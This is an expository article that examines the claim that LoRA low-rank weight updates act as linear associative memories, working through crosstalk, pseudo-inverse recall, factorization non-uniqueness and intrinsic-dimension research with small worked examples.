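# Low-rank weight updates as linear associative memory: the claims and the tests

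## What are low-rank updates and linear associative memories?

A low-rank update is an efficient way to change a neural network after its main training. The engineer leaves one of the network's large weight matrices unchanged and adds a second matrix of the same shape, built from far fewer numbers. A linear associative memory, which dates from 1972, is a matrix that stores pairs of vectors, so that multiplying it by the first vector of a pair gives back the second, or something near it. The two have the same algebraic form, and some recent work treats a low-rank update as literally a small memory, in which each piece of the update is a slot that holds something to respond to and something to output. Any matrix can be written in this form, so experiments are needed to find out what training actually puts into the pieces.

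### Matrices, outer products and rank

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called the hidden state. Most of the model's parameters are the entries of weight matrices, which multiply these lists. If the hidden state x has d_in entries and the weight matrix W has d_out rows and d_in columns, the product Wx is a list with d_out entries. Each layer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has six of these matrices. Four are in the attention module, which passes information between tokens, and two are in the feed-forward module, which processes each token separately.

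An outer product is about the simplest matrix there is. Take a column v with d_out entries and a row kᵀ with d_in entries (the T marks a vector laid on its side), and fill each cell of a table with the matching entry of v times the matching entry of k. With v = (2, 1) and k = (1, 3), the rows of the table are (2, 6) and (1, 3). Multiplying this matrix by an input x gives

(v kᵀ) x = v (k · x)

where k · x is the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The output therefore always lies along v, and the input settles only how much of v comes out. For x = (1, 1) the inner product is 4 and the output is (8, 4), four times v. An input at right angles to k produces nothing.

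The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it, so a single outer product has rank one. A matrix can have any rank up to the smaller of its two dimensions, and the weight matrices of trained networks typically reach that maximum.

### How LoRA builds an update

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a way to do it without altering the pre-trained matrix W₀ at all. Their method, low-rank adaptation, trains only a correction to W₀, and writes the correction as a product of two thin matrices:

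W = W₀ + ΔW, with ΔW = BA

B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The engineer chooses r, which is usually small. BA has the same shape as W₀, but its rank is at most r. At the start of training, A is random and B is zero, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did without the update. A constant factor, α/r, also multiplies the update, but it can be absorbed into B and ignored below.

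When r is small, B and A together have far fewer entries than W₀, r(d_in + d_out) instead of d_in · d_out. For example, a 12,288 × 12,288 attention matrix in GPT-3 has about 151 million entries. For a rank-4 update, B and A together have 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304, which is 1,536 times fewer.

Hu and colleagues wanted fine-tuning to take fewer resources. By adapting two of the attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3 at rank 4, they cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. That file contains the trained factors A and B, which together make up the adapter. A user can add BA to W₀ before running the model, so the adapted model is no slower than the original, and can subtract it to switch tasks. Hu and colleagues used a small r because they hypothesized that the change in weights during fine-tuning has a low "intrinsic rank". In their GPT-3 experiments, a rank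 of one or two was sometimes enough.

Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, call the method the de facto standard for fine-tuning with few trainable parameters. The 2021 experiments left the feed-forward matrices frozen, but engineers now often adapt every matrix in the layer. The experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) support the newer practice. On the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, adapting only the attention matrices at rank 256 gave worse results than adapting only the feed-forward matrices at rank 128, although both set-ups trained about the same number of parameters.

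Thinking Machines also write the update in the form that matters most for the comparison with memories. Multiplying B by A is the same as pairing each column of B with the matching row of A and adding up the outer products:

ΔW = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + bᵣaᵣᵀ

Each term is a rank-one component. Given a hidden state x, the first component adds b₁ scaled by a₁ · x to the output, the second adds b₂ scaled by a₂ · x, and so on for all r components. LoRA's design limits only the number of components, and training determines what each one does.

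### The memories of 1972

The associative memory is the same sum put to a deliberate use. Someone has n pairs of vectors to store, each made up of a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and adds up their outer products:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ, or W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ for short

To read the memory, they multiply it by an input:

Wx = Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · x)

The output is a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the input. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare the arrangement to a book with an index. The keys serve as addresses for finding things, and the values hold the content. In a linear memory, however, a lookup returns a weighted mixture of every page whose index entry resembles the query, rather than a single page.

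Amari, Anderson, Nakano and Kohonen all published versions of this idea in 1972, according to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Work on low-rank updates usually cites Kohonen and Anderson, who had rather different aims.

In *Correlation Matrix Memories*, Kohonen (1972) set out to design a memory device that used an ordinary matrix, tolerated damage and could be searched by content. Those two properties were already attracting interest in holographic storage. He meant the device to replace the "Lernmatrix", a switching matrix that Steinbuch had suggested earlier, and he expressly left aside what part such networks might play in a nervous system. A matrix linking every input signal to every output signal quickly becomes very large, so he spends much of the paper working out how far recall suffers if the builder keeps only a random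 sample of the entries. In a small simulation, he superimposed two patterns on a grid of 140 points, using 4,000 randomly wired memory elements. A key that closely resembled one of the patterns recalled it with some pieces missing, and an unrelated key recalled only faint traces of either.

*A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (Anderson, 1972) models memory in the brain with one large group of neurons projecting to another, an arrangement common in the cortex. The item to store, called a trace, is the pattern of activity across a whole group. When a pattern in the first group occurs together with a pattern in the second, each connection between the groups changes in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. Together, these products form the outer product of the two patterns, so the connections store the sum Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ. No neuron needs information from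 beyond its own connections. Presenting the first pattern again then produces the second, plus a calculable amount of noise.

The "interactive" in Anderson's title means that the stored items "add together in storage, they are not separated". *Little by Little* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats each row of A as a key and the matching column of B as its value, and cites Anderson in support of components that work as distinct units. The formula is the same in both papers, but the emphasis on separateness is new.

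### Crosstalk

Anderson's noise has an exact form, and Kohonen derived it in a few lines. Suppose the input is one of the stored keys, kⱼ. Substitute it into the reading formula and pull out the term that belongs to it:

W kⱼ = vⱼ ‖kⱼ‖² + Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · kⱼ), summing over every i other than j

The first term is the wanted value multiplied by the squared length of its key. The remaining terms, called crosstalk, add each of the other values multiplied by the dot product of its key and the input, which can be positive or negative.

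If the keys are orthonormal (each has length one and every pair is perpendicular), all the overlaps are zero, ‖kⱼ‖² is 1, and the memory returns vⱼ exactly. This condition is hard to meet, because a space of d_in dimensions can hold at most d_in mutually perpendicular vectors, and nobody arranges the hidden states of a real network to be perpendicular.

High dimensions reduce crosstalk a good deal. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that two random unit vectors in d dimensions overlap by only about 1/√d. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, that is roughly 0.009, so one other stored key hardly disturbs recall. But crosstalk from many keys adds up. According to *TANSAR* (2026), a paper on editable memories of this type, the expected squared size of the crosstalk for random, independent values is the sum of the squared overlaps. Ten thousand random keys at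 that width would give about 10,000/12,288, or 0.81, so the crosstalk would be about 0.9 times as long as the value it contaminates.

A case with two keys is small enough to check by hand. Let

k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

Both have length one, and their overlap is 0.6. Store v₁ under the first and v₂ under the second, so that W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ. Reading at k₁ gives

W k₁ = v₁ (1) + v₂ (0.6) = v₁ + 0.6·v₂

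Reading at k₁ gives v₁ + 0.6·v₂, which is the correct value plus 0.6 times the wrong one. Reading at k₂ gives 0.6·v₁ + v₂, which has the same degree of interference.

Neither pair is lost, however. The fault lies in the choice of vectors to put in the matrix, and Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973), in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*, showed how to choose better ones. Keep the same two inputs, which they call cues, but replace the stored keys by

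u₁ = (1, −0.75) and u₂ = (0, 1.25)

The inner product of u₁ with k₁ is 1, and with k₂ it is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The inner product of u₂ with k₁ is 0, and with k₂ it is 1. This makes u₁ and u₂ the dual vectors of the cues. With W = v₁u₁ᵀ + v₂u₂ᵀ, reading at k₁ returns exactly v₁, and reading at k₂ returns exactly v₂.

The general method uses the pseudo-inverse, which extends the ordinary matrix inverse to matrices that have none. If the cues are the columns of a matrix Q and the values are the columns of a matrix X, the memory is XQ⁺, where Q⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Q. The rows of Q⁺ are the dual vectors. Recall is perfect whenever the cues are linearly independent, meaning that no cue is a weighted sum of the others. This is a much weaker requirement than being perpendicular. When the cues are not independent, which is unavoidable with more cues than dimensions, the same formula minimizes the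 total squared error. *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021) also makes the point about independence and recommends finding the solution with the Widrow–Hoff rule, which corrects the matrix step by step according to its errors.

Kohonen's original rule can add a pair without using anything already in the matrix, but dual vectors depend on the whole set of cues, so a new cue that overlaps with the old ones generally changes all the dual vectors. They also grow longer as the cues overlap more. In the example, where the overlap is 0.6, both have length 1.25. With an overlap of 0.96, their length would be about 3.6, which would amplify errors in the input accordingly.

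After the correction, the stored key u₁ = (1, −0.75) is no longer the same as its cue, (1, 0). The two are about 37 degrees apart, and among inputs of length one, u₁ responds most strongly to (0.8, −0.6), which was never a cue. Anyone who inspected the matrix and took u₁ for the stored input would therefore be wrong, even though the memory works perfectly. Someone could make the same mistake with a row of A in a LoRA adapter. The row determines which inputs its component responds to, but it need not resemble any input from the training data.

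### Exact and argmax recall

Crosstalk does more or less harm depending on what counts as a correct answer. Exact recall requires the memory to output the stored value vector. Argmax recall requires only that the output have a larger inner product with the right value than with any other candidate.

The uncorrected memory from the example fails the first test and passes the second only for some values. Let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). Reading at k₁ gives (1, 0.6), which is not v₁, but the memory passes the second test because v₁ scores 1 and v₂ scores 0.6. If v₂ were (0, 2), the output would be (1, 1.2), and the memory would fail the second test too because v₂ would score 2.4 and v₁ only 1.

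Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, use the argmax test because it is closer to language modelling, where the final step picks one token from a fixed vocabulary. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, also use it and illustrate it with cities and countries, where the output for a city must score that city's country above all others. The idea goes back at least to 1972, when Kohonen suggested sorting patterns into classes by taking the largest output. Barnfield and colleagues give "exact retrieval" as another term for the argmax test, so a report of exact retrieval may not mean that the vector was recovered exactly.

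The gap between the two tests is widest in high dimensions. In the earlier example of ten thousand random keys, the crosstalk is 0.9 times as long as the value, so exact recall fails. But crosstalk from random values points in no particular direction, and *TANSAR* estimates its typical effect on any one candidate's score as its length divided by the square root of the dimension. Here that is about 0.008, while the right answer scores close to 1. This is why storage limits differ so much between the two criteria. The calculation requires independence, and *TANSAR* warns that it does not carry over to correlated keys, which the hidden states of related sentences presumably are.

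It is also unclear which test suits an adapter. The argmax test fits the last step of a language model, which selects a token. But most adapted matrices are in the middle of the network, and later layers receive their full output vector, including the crosstalk.

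## What does the key-value reading of a low-rank update claim?

Lu and colleagues, who first posted their paper in June 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, start from the pre-trained matrix. They define it as a linear associative memory of m key-value pairs, in which the inner product of a key with the input gives the "relevance" of that slot. They then write the LoRA update in the same way, so that the adapted layer computes

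(W₀ + BA)x = Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · x) + Σ bⱼ (aⱼ · x)

The first sum runs over the m pairs in the pre-trained matrix and the second over the r pairs in the update. Lu and colleagues conclude that a rank-r update "inserts r new key-value memory atoms" into the model's existing memory. In a summary for general readers, they liken each atom to a dictionary entry.

The conclusion goes well beyond the formula. It combines four claims, which need very different amounts of evidence:

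1. Identity: the update's output is a sum of the columns of B, weighted by the inner products of the input with the rows of A.
2. Selectivity: a component responds to inputs with a certain content and hardly at all to others.
3. Separateness: each component holds one item, which someone could remove or replace without disturbing the rest.
4. Insertion: fine-tuning puts new entries beside the old ones and leaves the old ones as they were.

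The claims run roughly from weakest to strongest, although insertion does not strictly depend on separateness. An update could leave all the old behaviour unchanged even if its own components were thoroughly mixed together. Lu and colleagues themselves complain that high-rank LoRA modules bundle many poorly specialized directions together, and they built a system to fix this. But their sentence about inserting atoms applies to any rank-r update.

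### Other keys and values in the same network

Researchers already used the words "key" and "value" for two other things in transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

One is attention, in which the model computes a key and a value for each token it reads by multiplying the token's hidden state by two trained matrices. It compares the current token's query, computed in a similar way, with all the keys so far, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. These keys and values change with the text, whereas the rows of A and the columns of B are fixed once training is over.

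The mathematics is still similar. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) reviews a derivation in which removing the softmax turns attention into a sum of outer products, one for each token. In effect, the model builds an associative memory matrix like those proposed in 1972 as it processes the tokens. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) accordingly treats attention as a short-term memory for the current context and the feed-forward layers as a long-term one. The vocabulary gets confusing when engineers apply LoRA to the matrix that produces attention's keys, because each component of that update then has a "value" that forms part of an attention "key".

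The other use comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. A feed-forward module has two weight matrices, and they take the keys from the first and the values from the second:

FF(x) = Σ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The two matrices together form one memory, whereas Lu and colleagues treat each matrix as a complete memory. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) makes a similar distinction between work on the feed-forward block and its own result, which covers any linear layer trained by gradient descent.

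When f is ReLU, a key that has a negative inner product with the input contributes nothing. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated only 10% to 50% of the 4,096 keys in each layer. Gershman and colleagues call a function in f's position a separation operator. A LoRA update has no separation operator, so a component with a negative inner product adds its value with the sign reversed, and a component contributes nothing only when the input is perpendicular to its key. Findings about feed-forward keys, such as the one in the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), therefore do not automatically apply to the rows of A.

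### The identity holds for every matrix

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) write in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, a paper on editing image generators, that "any matrix W can be used as an associative memory". This is true because multiplying a matrix by a vector x gives the sum of the matrix's columns, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of x. The columns can therefore serve as values, and the coordinate axes as their keys.

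This identity holds for a table of random numbers, for an untrained adapter whose r values are all still zero, and at every step of training, whether or not the adapter ever learns its task. No experiment could contradict it, so it gives no reason to expect one result over another. It is useful as notation and as a hint about where to look.

It does not even settle what the pairs are. Suppose a memory stores France (v₁) under Paris (k₁) and Italy (v₂) under Rome (k₂). Then

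v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ = ½(v₁ + v₂)(k₁ + k₂)ᵀ + ½(v₁ − v₂)(k₁ − k₂)ᵀ

The cross terms cancel when you multiply out the right-hand side. The left-hand side has one slot for each city. The right-hand side has one slot that responds to both cities and outputs a blend of the two countries, and another that responds to the difference between the cities and outputs the difference between the countries. Both sides are the same matrix, so they give the same output for every input.

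The general rule, which Sidiropoulos, De Lathauwer and colleagues (2016) give in *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, is that

BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A)

for any invertible r × r matrix M. The columns of BM and the rows of M⁻¹A form a new list of r values and r keys. There are infinitely many choices of M, and only those that reorder or rescale the components leave the list essentially the same. At rank one, nothing but rescaling is possible. From rank two upwards the split is never unique, as *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (2025) proves for the rank-two case. The same holds for a pre-trained matrix of rank m, with an m × m matrix in the middle. If m is 4,096, that matrix has almost 17 million entries to choose.

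This regrouping doesn't work in Geva and colleagues' formula, because the nonlinearity f sits between the keys and the values and stops M and M⁻¹ from cancelling, except in special cases such as reordering. The network therefore determines their keys, whereas the keys of a bare matrix depend on how we choose to factor it.

The number of pairs isn't fixed either, because Bau and colleagues, like Kohonen, also accept a least-squares fit to more pairs than dimensions. By that standard, any set of inputs can count as the stored keys, with the matrix's outputs for them as the values, and the error is then zero by construction.

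### Ways to choose the pairs

To speak of "the" pairs in a pre-trained matrix, someone has to bring in a further criterion. The obvious mathematical one is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which requires all the keys to be perpendicular to one another, and all the values too. *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (2017) gives it as an example of the strict conditions that make a matrix decomposition unique. (Components of equal strength remain ambiguous.)

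The SVD does not necessarily recover the stored key-value pairs. If the two overlapping keys from the earlier example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), are stored with the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), the SVD of that memory consists of the sum and difference components on the right-hand side of the Paris and Rome equation. It returns these blends instead of the original pairs because the keys are not perpendicular.

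Other criteria use information from outside the matrix. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (Janzamin, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives a simplified version of the psychologist Charles Spearman's work on intelligence, in which a table of students' test scores is the sum of a verbal component and a quantitative one. The components "overall ability" and "leaning towards words" would fit the same table equally well. The labels come from the psychologist's hypothesis, and the scores alone cannot confirm them.

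For language models, Bietti and colleagues start from known, nearly perpendicular embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and treat the matrix as a store of associations between them. They warn that the inputs to a transformer's matrices are often sums of several embeddings. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which adds facts to a model by changing its weights, does not list the old pairs. Its method assumes that the old keys resemble a random sample of inputs, and needs only a summary statistic of that sample. An adapter's factors A and B do provide one list of pairs, but the regrouping by M applies to that list too.

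### Evidence for selectivity

Any key, even a random one, has a larger inner product with some inputs than with others, so every component selects inputs in a weak sense. The claim that a component selects inputs is meaningful only if the inputs with the strongest responses have something in common and most other inputs get a response near zero.

Geva and colleagues' experiment on feed-forward keys is a good model for a test. They sampled 160 keys and found the 25 sentence openings in the training data that produced the strongest response from each. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns and found at least one for every key, such as text about television shows or text ending in a time range. Between 65% and 80% of the openings fitted a pattern. The experiment compared these results with what a random draw of sentences would look like, which is a rather weak baseline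 because the 25 inputs closest to a random direction may also resemble one another. A test on an adapter should therefore include random keys for comparison.

If a component's inner product with the input is nearly constant, the component adds nearly the same vector every time, which would count against selectivity. Engineers add a fixed vector on purpose in activation steering, a way to change a model's behaviour without training it. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* examines this connection in a simplified model with linear attention. It proves that rank-one updates to the value or output matrices confine all the resulting shifts in the hidden state to a single direction. Such an update could still be selective if the size of the shift depended strongly on content. The memory view would also be harder to defend if an adapter learned just as well with A frozen at its random starting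 values, because the keys would then not need to be learned.

### Evidence for separateness

Some networks have separate slots by design. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) uses memory layers with an explicit table of values. For each input, the layer compares a query with the keys, retrieves the few slots that match best and combines only those. Deleting a slot would not affect inputs that never retrieve it. In a standard LoRA update, nearly every component contributes to the output for every input, and later layers receive only the sum.

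The direct test is therefore to delete one component and see what the model loses. The component was a slot if the model loses one fact or skill and nothing else, but not if everything gets slightly worse. The experimenter should also delete components from a regrouped version of the same update, because if this removes single facts or skills just as cleanly, the original components have no special status. Another check is to retrain from a different random start. If both runs produced the same product BA but split it into different components, that would suggest that the split is an accident.

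There is some reason to doubt the key-value reading even where a nonlinearity makes the keys identifiable. Geva and colleagues compared the top token predicted by a whole feed-forward layer with the top token of each memory in it. In at least about 68% of their examples, the layer's top token matched none of the memories' top tokens, so its prediction usually came from a combination of memories. Lu and colleagues' system has a selection step, absent from a standard adapter, that keeps only the best-matching components, so its slots are partly separate by design.

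### Evidence for insertion

Since LoRA leaves W₀ itself untouched, in one sense no adapter rewrites anything. But the claim is about what the model does while the adapter is attached, and there a rank-one component can easily replace an old entry. Suppose the pre-trained matrix returns v_old for a key k of length one. Add a component with the same key and the value v_new − v_old. The output for k becomes

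v_old + (v_new − v_old) = v_new

Schlag and colleagues use this deliberately to update a memory. Their model reads the value stored under a key, then makes a single rank-one change that removes some or all of that value and writes the new one. Bau and colleagues also derive a rank-one update for overwriting an entry. To disturb the other entries as little as possible, it uses C⁻¹k* in place of the target key k*, where C summarizes the correlations among the existing keys. They used such updates to make an image generator draw treetops in place of the tops of church towers.

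Telling an insertion from a replacement requires comparing BA with W₀ on inputs that the model already handled. If BAx is tiny beside W₀x for those inputs, that supports insertion. If BAx cancels part of W₀x, the update is a replacement.

An adapter probably can't insert a new association perfectly. The new key would have to be perpendicular to all the old inputs, and once those span every dimension of the hidden state, only the zero vector qualifies. The adapter can then only keep the disturbance small.

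Insertion as a general claim is also in tension with Lu and colleagues' own account of forgetting, in which new tasks overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. To prevent this, they freeze the old components before adding more. Freezing keeps the stored numbers from changing, but a new component whose key overlaps with an old one can still change the output.

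## What does research on intrinsic dimension add to the case?

Lu and colleagues base the key-value reading on both Kohonen's formula and research on intrinsic dimension, which measures how few numbers someone has to train to solve a task. They conclude from this research that a model's weights "operate on a low-rank manifold" and so function as a collection of key-value pairs. But the research counts trainable numbers across a whole network, and a low count does not imply low rank or key-value pairs.

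### Training in a random subspace

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduces intrinsic dimension with a toy problem. The problem has 1,000 parameters and requires only that the first hundred add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on, until the last hundred add up to 10. These ten conditions leave a 990-dimensional space of solutions, so the problem's intrinsic dimension is the remaining 10.

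Nobody can count the conditions in a real network this way, so Li and colleagues estimate the number by experiment. They string all D parameters of the network into one long vector θ and write it as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the starting point, P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers. Training changes only z, which starts at zero. With d = 2, the network can move only within a random plane through θ₀. Li and colleagues repeat the training with larger values of d until the network reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training, and they call that d the intrinsic dimension. They chose 90% because the dimension needed for full performance varied widely and sometimes came close to D.

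| Task | Network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | LeNet (convolutional) | 44,426 | 290 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| MNIST with random labels | fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |

The first network therefore needed only 0.4% as many trainable numbers as it has parameters. Across 20 fully connected networks for MNIST, size had little effect on the intrinsic dimension, which varied by a factor of only 1.33 while the parameter count varied 24-fold. The intrinsic dimension was much higher for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, though Li and colleagues could establish only that it was above 500,000.

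The random-label result matters most for a theory of memory, because an associative memory is meant to store arbitrary pairs. With the correct labels, that network had an intrinsic dimension of about 750. With random labels, it had to memorize 50,000 unrelated answers, and its intrinsic dimension rose to 190,000, or 3.8 per label. The low intrinsic dimensions came from tasks with a pattern to learn.

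### From image networks to language models

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used the same equation with the pre-trained weights as θ₀. With d = 1,000, a full random matrix for RoBERTa-Large would take up 1.42 terabytes, so they used a structured substitute that is quick to compute. They also trained a separate scale for each layer.

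RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters, reached the 90% mark with 207 trained numbers on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, and with 774 on QQP, a similar test for questions. The smaller RoBERTa-Base needed 896 on each. BERT-Base, an older model, needed 1,608 on MRPC and 8,030 on QQP.

The threshold is rather lenient for tasks like these. Hu and colleagues report 90.9% accuracy for full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, a yes-or-no task. By that figure, training the 207 numbers only had to bring the model to about 82% accuracy.

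The trends in intrinsic dimension are more informative than any single figure. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily, although pre-training did not use the data from those tasks. It also tended to be lower in larger models, but this evidence is weaker because the existing models they compared also differed in their pre-training. Size had hardly affected intrinsic dimension in the 2018 networks, which started from random weights, so the trend presumably reflects what larger models learn in pre-training.

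Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret the intrinsic dimension as the length of the shortest description of a task, given what the pre-trained model already contains. This is a claim about the model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't establish what form the weight update takes.

### How dimension turned into rank

Hu and colleagues drew inspiration for LoRA from both papers, but their hypothesis of a low "intrinsic rank" was a new assumption because neither paper had measured rank.

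Later summaries tend to omit this step. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the intrinsic-dimension hypothesis in terms of "parameters related to the intrinsic rank". *FedSubMuon* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning across many separate machines, more accurately calls LoRA a structured version of the low-dimension principle. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) measures intrinsic dimension by counting LoRA parameters, on the grounds that random projections are hard to optimize in larger models. This is a reasonable way to compare tasks, but it can't test whether fine-tuning needs only low-rank changes, because it doesn't try any other kind.

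A 2 × 2 example shows that the number of trainable parameters in an update is different from its rank. Let the update be t times the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). It has one trainable number, t, but its rank is two whenever t is not zero, because neither row is a multiple of the other. The outer product of two nonzero vectors (a, b) and (c, d) has rank one, but it is written with four numbers.

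The same thing happens in a large network. With d = 1, the matrix P is a single column of D random entries. Each of the network's weight matrices gets a block of these entries, which almost certainly has full rank when arranged in the matrix's shape. Training one number therefore changes every weight matrix by a full-rank amount. By contrast, rank-one LoRA on a single attention matrix of GPT-3 trains 24,576 numbers, more than a hundred times as many as RoBERTa-Large needed for MRPC.

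*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane is certain to meet the set of solutions. It also suggests looser versions, which are closer to the 90% rule. The paper proves that shuffling the parameters of every solution in the same way does not change this number. Such a shuffle can, however, change the rank of an update. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank 1,000. Moving all the ones into the first row reduces the rank to one. Because the intrinsic dimension stays the same, the rank of an update cannot in general be worked out from it.

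Rank has to be measured separately. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping measure stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values (the strengths of the components in its SVD) divided by the largest of those squares. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4 but a stable rank of only 1.03, because one direction dominates. Awofeso and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa models on three language tasks, with r set anywhere from 1 to the full dimension of the layer, and found that the stable rank of BA rose much more slowly than r.

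This is direct evidence that trained LoRA updates concentrate in a few directions, at least on those tasks. It also counts slightly against the statement that a rank-r update inserts r new memory entries. At high r, a few directions account for most of the update, so r is a poor count of what training has added.

Lu and colleagues' conclusion would not follow even if the update had exactly low rank, because a matrix of any rank can be written in key-value form. Their sentence is also about the weights themselves, which typically have full rank, whereas the experiments concern changes to the weights.

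### Fine-tuning with thirteen numbers

The count of trained numbers has since fallen much further. LoRA itself can't go very low, because even rank-one adapters train about 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got round this with a method called TinyLoRA:

ΔW = UΣRVᵀ, with R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ

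U, Σ and V are frozen and hold the strongest components of the pre-trained matrix's SVD, usually just two. Each Pᵢ is a small, frozen random matrix. Training sets only the u numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many matrices can share.

Morris and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and earns a reward for a correct final answer. The model scored 91% with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

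It is unclear how much of the 91% is due to the 13 numbers, because the paper gives two scores for the untrained model. The text says 76%, but the results table lists 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version. The gain is therefore either 15 points or less than 4. If 88.2% is right, the untrained model already passes the 90% threshold, and the intrinsic dimension of GSM8K for this model is zero. The results on MATH-500, a harder test, are more convincing. The model scored 64.6% before training, 74.6% with 13 numbers and 78.2% with full fine-tuning.

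*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on ten models, with all the adapted matrices in a model sharing the same few numbers. On MATH-500, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.9 points with four numbers, 16.9 with 256, and 28.5 with a LoRA adapter of 81 million. With up to four numbers, Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points on either of the two main tests. LoRA improved Llama and Mistral by about 19 points on GSM8K, so useful changes existed for those two models, but TinyLoRA's random subspace apparently did not contain them.

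Morris and colleagues likewise found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models. They mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. The figure of thirteen parameters is strikingly low, probably because the model was well suited to the task.

TinyLoRA is also an odd fit for the key-value reading. In the version that Kulkarni and colleagues used, a single trained number can change 196 matrices at once, each by a matrix of rank at most two, for a total of up to 392 rank-one components. The keys lie within the two strongest input directions of each pre-trained matrix, and the values within its two strongest output directions. The keys, the values and the random mixture that pairs them are all fixed before training begins. Training sets only the scale and sign of the combined update, so it doesn't write any keys or values.

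The trained numbers can't serve as memory slots either. In the 2018 method, each entry of z moves parameters throughout the network. Rotating the columns of P among themselves gives a different set of d numbers for the same set of possible networks. The same freedom made it possible to regroup the pairs in the Paris and Rome memory.

### Why so few numbers can be enough

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge to solve the problems, and that training mainly changes its style, for instance by making its answers longer. One result from Kulkarni and colleagues fits this well. They scored each model both on answers sampled at random from its predictions and on the answer it gives when it always picks the most likely next token. In one set of runs, they used reinforcement learning to train just four numbers in the base Qwen2.5-7B, using only the MATH training problems.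 Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 7.5 points from 43.5% with sampled answers, but barely changed from 64.0% when it always picked the most likely token (−0.1 points).

So the model could already solve many of these problems, and training mostly made its random samples more reliable. Larger updates may do more than that, since with 16 numbers the second score also rose, by 4.6 points.

*Neural Thickets* (2026) offers a geometric explanation for why random directions work. Weight settings specialized for many different tasks are densely packed around the pre-trained weights, so a small random subspace has a good chance of containing a useful change. On this account, pre-training makes improvements easy to find by moving the weights into such a region.

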